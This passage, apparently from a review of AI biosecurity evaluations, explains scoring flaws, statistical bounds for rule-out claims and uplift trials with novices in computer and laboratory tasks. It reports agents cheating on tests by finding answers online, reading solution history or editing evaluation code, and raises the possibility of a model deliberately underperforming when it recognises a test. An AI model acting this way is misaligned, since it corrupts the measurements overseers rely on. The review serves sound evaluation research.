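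OpenAI has kept some of the older tests. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) lists an open-ended version of the LAB-Bench protocol questions and a multi-select virology test alongside newer tasks on predicting how proteins behave. The GPT-6.2 system card, published in November, added several formats that Turner had not seen before (*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

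One of them, Bio-Probe, uses 21 unpublished experimental results that OpenAI collected from seven academics. The model receives the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. A model is unlikely to have memorized unpublished results, which avoids a common scoring problem. But 21 results are too few for a precise score. If the answers were simply right or wrong and a model got about half of them right, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 30% to 70%. It should probably be wider still, because results from the same academic are likely to resemble each other.

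EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent new computational methods, such as one that predicts how stable a protein is. A method's accuracy is easy to score because OpenAI can check its predictions against results the model hasn't seen. OpenAI grades the method's novelty separately, and that grade depends much more on opinion.

In a third new test, run by Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out several weeks of laboratory work in simulation. It had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, design the experiments, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes, with no guidance after the start. This test covers far more of the work than a question set does, but its score also depends on the simulator's accuracy. If clumsy handling that would ruin a real sample does no harm in the simulator, the score will be too high. OpenAI wrote that it does not yet have an indicative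 threshold for concerning uplift on this test, so for now the result gives little support to a claim in either direction.

OpenAI also tried a new kind of expert red-teaming. Two experts in pandemic science used short, open-ended prompts to see whether a version of the model without safeguards would come up with new biological threats. They found the model weak at this. The prompts were meant to imitate an adversary with no specialized knowledge, so the result is less informative about what a trained biologist who knows what to ask could get from the model.

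### When the marks are wrong

Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark but give credit for lucky guesses. Written answers largely remove the luck, but a person or an automated grader has to judge them. Agents, which take many steps and use tools, can also reach a right answer through the wrong process.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs, which record everything an agent did during a test, and compared their findings with reports from several testing organizations. Some agents had scored too high. Cybersecurity agents found the hidden strings for capture-the-flag tasks in online blogs, and coding agents looked up the finished solution in a project's version history. A few edited the evaluation code to report success.

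Other scores were too low. In some tests, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. A marking bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks from METR, understated the ability of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and overly strict marking in CORE-Bench understated that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. Kirgis and colleagues did their own case study of a test in which agents handle airline customers' requests. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had hidden nearly half of the agents' ability to succeed five times out of five. Requiring success in all five runs magnifies small faults. If a faulty task spoils one run in ten, even a perfect agent will succeed in all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

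Scores that are too high can lead to a false rule-in claim, which may delay a developer and cost it money, but scores that are too low can lead to a false rule-out claim, which is worse. So when a developer wants to show that a model can't do something, the logs of the model's failures are the most valuable to read. In the LABBench2 protocol questions, for instance, the model has to name a single important error, and it could lose the mark for pointing out a real weakness that the question writer hadn't planted.

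Refusals are a particular problem in biology. When Turner used AI agents to fact-check the biosecurity review, nearly every model refused at some point, although the work was harmless. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 49 of the other 80 right. It scores 49% if refusals count as failures and 61% if they are left out. The 61% figure is the better estimate of ability if the refused questions were about as hard as the rest. If the model refused the most specialized ones, 61% could be too high.

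SecureBio also rewrote the VCT to make it more resistant to shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. The similar scores are evidence that the model was not exploiting clues in the wording, which should have helped it less on the new version.

Graders need testing too. Simple agreement between two graders can be misleading when most answers are wrong. If two graders each reject 90% of the answers at random, they will still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of them. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa:

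κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two graders agreed on 85% of the answers, kappa would be 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17, barely better than chance. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on testing agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure. Caban picked the papers to cover particular problems, so the proportion may differ in the field as a whole. For scores that decide whether a model is deployed, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. To reach a kappa of 0.80, the graders in the example would have to agree on about 96% of the answers.

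Caban also examined five widely used set-ups for testing agents and couldn't quantify how reliable the grading was in any of them. Most graded with a single fixed rule, so there was no second grader to compare it with. But a fixed rule can be consistently wrong. In an earlier audit that Caban cites, agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar fault in R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognize unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Its headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of records labelled unsafe that really are) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

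F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. This puts it ahead of five of the 21 models, even though all five can tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Wang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the safe records and its accuracy on the unsafe ones, and on this measure the program scores only 0.5. R-Judge doesn't measure a dangerous capability, but calculating what a program with no knowledge would score is easy and would work for any biology test.

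### No successes in fifty runs

Suppose now that the marks are right, and go back to the developer whose model failed all 50 runs on a practice network. Its true success rate could still be above zero. Call the rate *p*, and assume that the runs are independent. The chance that all *n* runs fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance is exactly 5%:

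(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 runs, this gives 5.8%. If the true success rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one success. A common approximation is 3/*n*, known in medicine as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

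| Runs, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Successes at that rate in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | about 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

Three hundred failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 100 in 10,000 attempts, and a widely used model may get far more than 10,000 attempts. Clean results also do little to distinguish one low rate from another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of a test of 520 runs with no harmful output. That result is 0.77 times as likely from a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 runs as from one that does so once in 2,000. A reviewer who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the worse one only from 50% to about 44%.

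*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes a formal test for this problem. The developer names a threshold success rate in advance, and may conclude that the model's rate is below it only if there are too few successes for the threshold rate to be plausible. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied the test to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had run too few trials to show that the rate was below the threshold their policy claims implied.

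A short test can also fail a harmless model. With a threshold of 1% and 300 runs, a model passes only if it never succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 0.2%, well under the threshold, will pass only 55% of the time.

To reduce the number of runs needed, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a sequential test, in which the tester weighs the evidence after every run and stops when it is strong enough. For example, suppose the threshold is 1% and the developer hopes to show that the model's true success rate is nearer 0.1%. A failure is about 1.009 times as likely at the lower rate as at the threshold (0.999/0.99), and a success is a tenth as likely. The tester multiplies these factors together after each run and declares the model below the threshold once the product reaches 19, which keeps the risk of wrongly clearing the model at about 5%. If the product falls to 1/19, the tester stops and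 rejects the developer's claim.

With no successes, the test ends after 326 runs. A single success adds about 250 runs. For a model whose true rate is 0.1%, the test takes a little over 400 runs on average, while a fixed-length test needs 628 to pass that model about as reliably. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report needing up to 40% fewer runs on average when the capability is absent.

They also correct for testing many capabilities at once. If a developer makes ten separate claims of absence, each with a 5% risk of error, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 40%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by ten. This raises the number of clean runs needed per capability for a 1% threshold from 299 to 528.

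Few safety tests come with even the simplest of these calculations. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals.

### Why more runs cannot replace more questions

The bound of 5.8% assumes that the 50 runs are independent draws from the kind of task the claim is about. Fifty attempts at the same task don't meet that assumption. For example, a model might always succeed on one practice network in 20 and never on the others. If the developer picks one network at random and runs the model on it 50 times, there is a 95% chance that all 50 runs fail. If the developer picks 50 networks at random and runs the model once on each, that chance drops to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

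Real models behave somewhat like this. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, the model would have solved about 96% within four. Instead, it failed all four attempts at most of the tasks it failed the first time.

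The uncertainty in an average score therefore has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the luck of each run. With *k* questions and *r* runs of each:

variance of the score = (variance between questions) / *k* + (variance between runs) / (*k* × *r*)

Extra runs of the same questions reduce only the variance between runs. Suppose a model gets half of the possible questions right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for a true average of 50%. The variance between questions is 0.4², or 0.16, and the variance between runs of the same question is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09.

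| Design | Total runs | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, 1 run each | 20 | 11.2 points |
| 20 questions, 10 runs each | 200 | 9.2 points |
| 20 questions, 1,000 runs each | 20,000 | 8.9 points |
| 200 questions, 1 run each | 200 | 3.5 points |

Two hundred runs on new questions provide far more evidence about a model's ability than 20,000 runs on old ones. But developers have a reason to rerun old questions instead, because that takes only computing power, while writing good new biology questions requires biologists.

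Questions can also be so similar that they hardly count as separate. LABBench2 has 400 questions on DNA and protein sequences, generated from 20 templates with 20 variants each. If results within a template had a correlation of 0.5, the 400 questions would provide about as much information as 38 independent ones.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), an unrelated test with almost the same name, shows the effect in real results. It has 20 tasks, built from the records of real laboratories, in which an agent has to decide what to do next. It marks each decision on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria, and each model attempted each task once. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, with a 95% interval from 34% to 48%. If the 400 or so marks had been independent, the interval would have been roughly 36% to 46%.

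An average can also hide which tasks a model solves reliably. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes how testers usually estimate the chance that a model can solve each task, then combine these estimates into a single figure. An average of 50% could come from a model that is unreliable at every task or from one that always solves half of them. The second model is probably more useful to an attacker, who can choose which tasks to give it.

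Even a large set of questions supports a claim only about the range of questions it represents, and most sets contain whatever their writers thought of. Laurent and colleagues used a better method to choose the databases for their database questions. They analysed 1,000 recent biology papers to find the databases researchers use most, then added others that their experts suggested, for a total of 43. Knowing how the databases were chosen at least lets a reader judge whether they are a fair sample.

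### What tools, training and budget do to a score

All of these calculations describe the model as the testers ran it, and the same model may score much higher with better elicitation. Kirgis and colleagues report that supplying missing tools frequently improved performance by more than 10%. Models did worse in open-source scaffolds after their developers trained them further, so an outside tester who uses such a scaffold may underestimate them.

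The computing budget may matter most for a rule-out claim. Kirgis and colleagues cite results in which each tenfold increase in the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved the performance of cybersecurity agents by about the same amount, over several orders of magnitude. If a model on such a curve solved 20% of the tasks with one million tokens and 30% with ten million, the best guess for 100 million would be 40%. A test that stops at ten million tokens is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

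Reilly and colleagues found that agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the models had the knowledge they needed. Low scores on LabBench are therefore weak evidence about what a model could do for someone who knows enough to supply the hint.

Testers also face deadlines that people who want to misuse a model do not. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

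A model may also recognize that it is taking a test, or do badly on purpose. OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz noted that scores on OpenAI's High-level biology tests had slipped slightly and worried that the model might be holding back. Small drops can have many harmless causes, and a model that recognizes a test does not necessarily underperform on it. Still, the possibility of deliberate underperformance weakens every rule-out claim that depends on failures, because the zero-success bound limits only how often the model succeeds when it behaves as it did in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a related warning about its alignment tests, saying that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

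### Evidence that would strengthen the two inferences

For scoring, reading the logs is probably the best value, since Kirgis and colleagues say it costs far less than running additional evaluations. A developer that reports 50 failures could have someone read all 50 and publish how many came from a broken tool, a refusal or a strict grader. It could also have specialists mark a sample of the answers without seeing the automatic marks. This would show how often the grader misses a correct answer, which affects the zero-success bound. If the grader catches only 80% of real successes, the upper bound on the true success rate after 50 recorded failures rises from 5.8% to 5.8% / 0.8, or about 7.3%.

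For generalization, the developer could write down what range of tasks the claim covers and how it drew the questions, then keep the questions private and replace some of them for each new model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) explains why secrecy matters. If a test asks a model to find a software flaw that was in its training data, the model may remember the solution, and the test will not measure its ability to find new flaws. Cutting off internet access stops the model from looking up the answer, but makes the test less like a real attack, in which the attacker would be online. New questions avoid both problems, but they are expensive.

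Gekker and colleagues also want experts to agree on the threshold during test design, to avoid arguments about it after the results are in. Combining this with the ICML paper's method would mean publishing the threshold rate, the number of questions and the stopping rule before the first run. The confidence interval should treat questions, or groups of similar questions, as the unit of analysis, rather than individual runs.

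Elicitation is harder to fix because nobody can try every prompt and tool. Developers could still report the score at several computing budgets, each ten times the last. If the score levels off, that is some evidence that more computing power wouldn't change the result. If it is still rising at the largest budget, the score partly reflects how much computing power the developer used, and any claim that rules out the capability would need to explain why attackers won't use more.

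## Controlled trials: does a model help people do the dangerous task?

Even a carefully measured test score doesn't show how much a model helps the person using it, and several capability thresholds depend on that help. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, depends on how much the model helps a novice. An uplift trial measures this help. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, called arms. Both arms attempt the same task with internet access, but only one can also use AI models. Because the assignment is random, the arms should be about equally able on average, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the models.

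Researchers report that difference in several ways. Suppose 1% of people succeed without a model and 3% succeed with one. The risk ratio is 3 (statisticians use "risk" for the probability of any outcome, even a success), and the gain is 2 percentage points. If the rates were 20% and 60%, the risk ratio would still be 3, but the gain would be 40 points. If 1,000 people tried, the model would add 20 successes at the lower rates and 400 at the higher ones. A risk ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate, which is how often people succeed without a model.

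Some researchers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds ratio is the odds in one arm divided by the odds in the other. It is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but if 20% of one arm and 60% of the other succeed, the odds ratio is 1.5/0.25, or 6, while the risk ratio is 3. Anyone who mistakes the odds ratio for a risk ratio will overestimate how much the model helped.

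### Attack plans on paper

In the early trials, people wrote attack plans, which experts then graded. In a 2024 study, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without models from the summer of 2023, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, so a difference at least that large would be common even if the models had no effect. Also in 2024, OpenAI published a similar trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. With the model, the accuracy of the biologists' answers was 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale and that of the students' answers was 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

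Anthropic saw larger effects in 2025, when it had people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Gupta and colleagues list the uplift as 2.53-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with Claude Sonnet 4. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4. But some trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants, and a plan that scores 2.53 times as high is not necessarily 2.53 times as likely to work.

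Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a more structured trial. They recruited people with little or no relevant education and had them plan attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some participants planned without a model, some with one, and some wrote a plan without a model and then revised it with one. This design separates help in starting a plan from help in improving one. Model-assisted plans sometimes contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A model can give excellent instructions that add little to what a person could have found on the internet, and detecting this requires a control group.

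Even a well-run planning trial relies on an expert's opinion of whether a plan would work. Two larger trials of mid-2025 models measured success more objectively. One mostly used questions with known answers, and the other used physical samples.

### Novices at the keyboard

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Participants with models could consult several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

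Novices were much more accurate with models. After statistical adjustment, their accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a gain of about 12 points and a ratio of about 3.5. The researchers describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, and on a test about human pathogens it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%.

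Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert baseline. The comparison favored the novices because they had up to an hour and a half for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and no AI. A fairer conclusion is that a novice with a model and plenty of time can match a hurried specialist on written questions.

The models usually scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, for instance, the models alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. However, a few participants found questions from that set online, so the higher score may not mean that novices used the models well.

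The models gave no measurable advantage on a long virology design task, where the control arm scored 58% and the model arm 53%. The researchers had given every participant the research paper the task was based on, and they suspect that this left participants with reading to do rather than information to find. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may have come from help finding the right source.

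Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This figure comes from an automated analysis of what participants wrote, so it includes anyone who had trouble but didn't mention it. The analysis also looks unreliable on this subject, because it detected refusals by AI models in the writing of 25% of participants with models and 22% of those without, who weren't supposed to be using any. The safeguards clearly didn't stop the group as a whole, but it is hard to tell how often they hindered individual participants.

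Another weakness of the trial is its small sample of novices. It had a decent sample of roughly 200 written questions, but only ten people answered them, each alternating between working with models and working without them. Some participants also had experience testing and prompting language models, so they may have got more out of the models than an ordinary beginner would.

### Novices at the bench

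*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the tasks formed a core workflow that imitates making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

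The researchers supplied the equipment and materials but no instructions, so participants had to work out what to do and which materials to ask for. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before being randomly assigned to one of two arms. The 77 people in the model arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, while the 76 in the other arm had only the internet. Staff who didn't know which arm a sample came from judged whether it met the criteria for success.

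Four people in the model arm finished the core workflow (5.2%), against five in the internet arm (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the difference was −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The success rates for the separate tasks, from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, look better for the models:

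| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The model arm's advantage in growing cells just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the advantage was significant, with 80% of the model arm succeeding against 63% of the other arm. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because attendance came after random assignment, so the people who stayed in each arm may no longer have been alike, and because the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. Participants with models also grew cells successfully about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided four of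 the tasks into 22 steps, the model arm was ahead on 21 of them, but the same people pass through successive steps, so these results are far from independent.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI assistance makes success on a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and success on the core workflow 1.32 times as likely (0.69 to 2.35). They turned to this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and with only five tasks, the estimate for a typical task depends heavily on how typical those five are. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the interval also includes the possibility that AI assistance slightly reduces success.

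### What 153 people can detect

Experts and professional forecasters had expected a bigger effect. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also covers what they thought such an effect would mean for outbreak risk. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial needed about 75 people per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% (90% power). But so few people finished that the trial was much less sensitive than planned.

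A standard approximation gives the smallest gain that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, with *n* people in each arm and a one-sided 5% test like the one the researchers used:

gain ≈ (1.645 + 0.84) × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

Here *p*₁ is the success rate without models, *p*₂ is the rate with them, and the square root is the standard error of the difference. An observed gain has to exceed 1.645 standard errors to count as significant, and the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for that to happen 80% of the time. With 76 people per arm and rates of 6.6% and 20%, the standard error is 5.4 points and the detectable gain is 13.4 points. So the trial could reliably detect an effect only if models tripled the success rate, to about 20%.

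The trial could easily have missed smaller effects. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the formula above, a trial would need about 250 people in each arm to detect a doubling of the success rate with 80% power.

The trial's result is still hard to reconcile with the gain of over 20 points that the researchers had planned for, because the interval for the difference ends at 6.9 points. It supports a claim such as "mid-2025 models did not raise novices' completion of this workflow by much more than 7 points", but not the claim that the models gave no uplift. At a base rate of 6.6%, a gain of 7 points would double the number of successes.

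A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States was too small for its numbers alone to settle whether a model helps. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten staff members with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would give the o1 group a lead at least that large about 26% of the time. Experts also stepped in when people were stuck, which may have blurred the comparison.

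The Los Alamos team learned more from watching participants work. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could process video and sound repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none, and users of o1 complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should record in detail where people succeed or fail rather than run formal significance tests. They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, because easier tasks leave little room for AI to improve people's performance.

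If a task is so hard that almost everyone in both arms fails, as happened in the larger trial, the final result is uninformative. Romero-Severson and colleagues' partial remedy is to divide the task into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. Giving up on significance tests seems too pessimistic, though, since the larger trial did exclude a large effect.

### The same models, two kinds of task

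The computer-based trial and the laboratory trial together are the most direct public test of the extrapolation inference in biology. Both tested novices in 2025 with models from the same three companies.

| | Computer-based trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | 57 novices, ten of whom answered all the written questions | 153 novices |
| Tasks | About 200 questions, plus a few coding and design tasks | Five laboratory tasks, three of them core |
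| Time | Up to 13 hours for one task | 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Safeguards | On | Classifiers off |
| Success | A correct answer | A physical sample that passes a measurement |
| Success rate | About 5% without models, over 17% with them | 6.6% without models, 5.2% with them |
| Risk ratio | About 3.5 | 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62) |

If the control arm's accuracy in the computer-based trial was 5%, the interval for that trial's odds ratio corresponds to risk ratios from about 2.4 to 5.3. This range barely overlaps with the laboratory trial's interval, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the trials.

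For novices in mid-2025, a model's score on a biology question set was a poor guide to how much it would help them in a laboratory. Novices with models usually scored lower than the models alone, even on the same questions. Their advantage over people with only the internet then became too small to detect in laboratory work.

The trials also differed in ways unrelated to hand skills, which confounds the comparison. The laboratory participants had unlimited attempts and could tell from failed experiments that something was wrong, so the internet arm had weeks to catch up. The people answering written questions got no such feedback. Both laboratory arms also had access to online videos, and participants in both named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A better test would give the same people written questions about a workflow and then have them carry it out.

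### Wrong advice or unpractised hands?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, found that novices' inability to carry out good advice from the models explains only part of the laboratory result. The researchers read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer.

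Of the 77 people in the model arm, 60 requested materials. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and four more had the right pieces but used the wrong method. The last attempts of the other 29 could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which made the failures seem to come from the lab work, but many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

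So 31 of the 60 were trying something that would have failed no matter who did it. They made the wrong choice on a screen, so clumsiness can't explain it, and the conversations show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed models recommending wrong sequences and materials. But 17 people failed with a workable combination and method, so the physical work was an obstacle too.

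Rodriguez and colleagues calculate that the success rate at the bench "could be as high as 41%" (12 of 29). The rate for the whole group is probably lower, because the 29 had already got through a difficult step and so were probably more careful or better informed than the others, which tends to help at the bench too. If the other 31 had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the model arm would have completed the task, or 32%. If they had succeeded half as often, the figure would be 24%. In the internet arm, 18% completed the task.

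Using last attempts may also inflate the 41%. Someone who chose the right combination, ruined the experiment through a handling error and then switched to a wrong combination would count as having chosen wrongly and be left out of the 29.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these consequential mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. A new trial might therefore find more uplift even if the novices were no more skilled. But better advice is still a proxy for success in the lab, and the reanalysis can't show how much that advice would improve the final result.

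### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words, such as the feel of a delicate procedure or an expert's sense that something looks wrong. Many people see it as a natural protection against biological weapons, because a model can supply text but not practice. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that skill, rather than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also describes limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts who use AI.

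In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a whole protocol reliably and recognize common failures, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that 7,500 students, including some in high school, compete each year to engineer organisms.

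The laboratory trial offers some support for each side. More than half of the internet arm learned to grow human cells without a teacher or AI, although the task requires sterile technique and a trained eye. This fits the view that basic skills are easy to pick up. Yet only about 6% of all participants completed three core tasks in eight weeks, even with a fully equipped laboratory. In addition, most of the students Jia and colleagues mention have teachers and classmates, which a lone attacker might not have.

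The main disagreement is about which skills a dangerous project requires. Jia and colleagues hold that the simplest route to harm needs only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, a novice willing to practise for a few months can learn the physical skills, and reliable advice becomes the scarcer resource, which models are getting better at providing. If every route instead involves problems that only an expert could diagnose, inexperience will remain a barrier for longer, unless models learn to diagnose those problems too. Trials with harmless organisms can measure how quickly people learn basic skills, but they can't establish whether those skills are enough.

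### How a trial differs from a real attempt

An ethical trial cannot reproduce a real attack, so applying its result to one always involves some extrapolation. The differences between the trial and a real attack affect the success rate and the uplift separately. For example, anything that hinders both arms equally makes success rarer but may leave the risk ratio unchanged. The table shows the likely direction of each bias in the laboratory trial.

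| Difference | Measured success rate | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: participants earned an hourly wage and a completion bonus, and 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. | Too low for a determined attacker. | Unclear; determination helps with or without a model. |
| Time: participants had eight weeks and could not study at home. | Too low. | Unclear; more time also helps people learn from the internet. |
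| Skill: participants had little experience in laboratories and only four hours of training with models. | Too low for anyone with training. | Probably too low, because trained people can ask better questions and notice wrong advice. |
| Supplies: the researchers provided a working laboratory and all the materials. | Too high. | Too low if models help people obtain supplies. |
| Organism: the virus was harmless and easier to make than influenza. | Too high. | Unclear. |
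| Workflow: participants did the tasks separately and never had to combine them. | Too high. | Too low if models are good at planning the whole. |
| Safeguards: the models ran without safety classifiers. | Too high for ordinary users in the model arm. | Too high for a well-protected product, about right for someone who gets past the protection. |
| Model generation: the models date from mid-2025. | Too low for users of current models. | Probably too low for current models. |

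Nobody knows how large these biases are, so we can't add them up. They push the measured success rate in both directions, but most of those with a clear effect on uplift suggest that the trial underestimated it. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The list also helps identify which trials would be most useful next. Active Site mentions testing people with more training, such as doctoral students. They may reach a dangerous level of ability first because they start closer to it. OpenAI's 2024 trial gave some evidence for this, since biologists gained more than students, though the difference might have been due to chance.

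### Trials with 2026 models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the eight-week trial with 2026 models, although Active Site says it intends to run more trials. The newer trials are smaller or test something else. Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD biologists scored 0.64 on a written protocol task with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. In a related test, reviewers assessed complete plans for a catastrophe and found none fully viable.

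The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, includes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The trial tested whether Reflection's new model, Beam, gave more help than Kimi K3, another developer's model. Graders checked each plan for 14 features that a workable plan should have. With so few participants, one outlier made the comparison unreliable. Reflection nevertheless concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A small, noisy sample can't support that conclusion, because it makes real uplift hard to detect. Reflection also notes that the trial covered only one pathogen and no laboratory work, and it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

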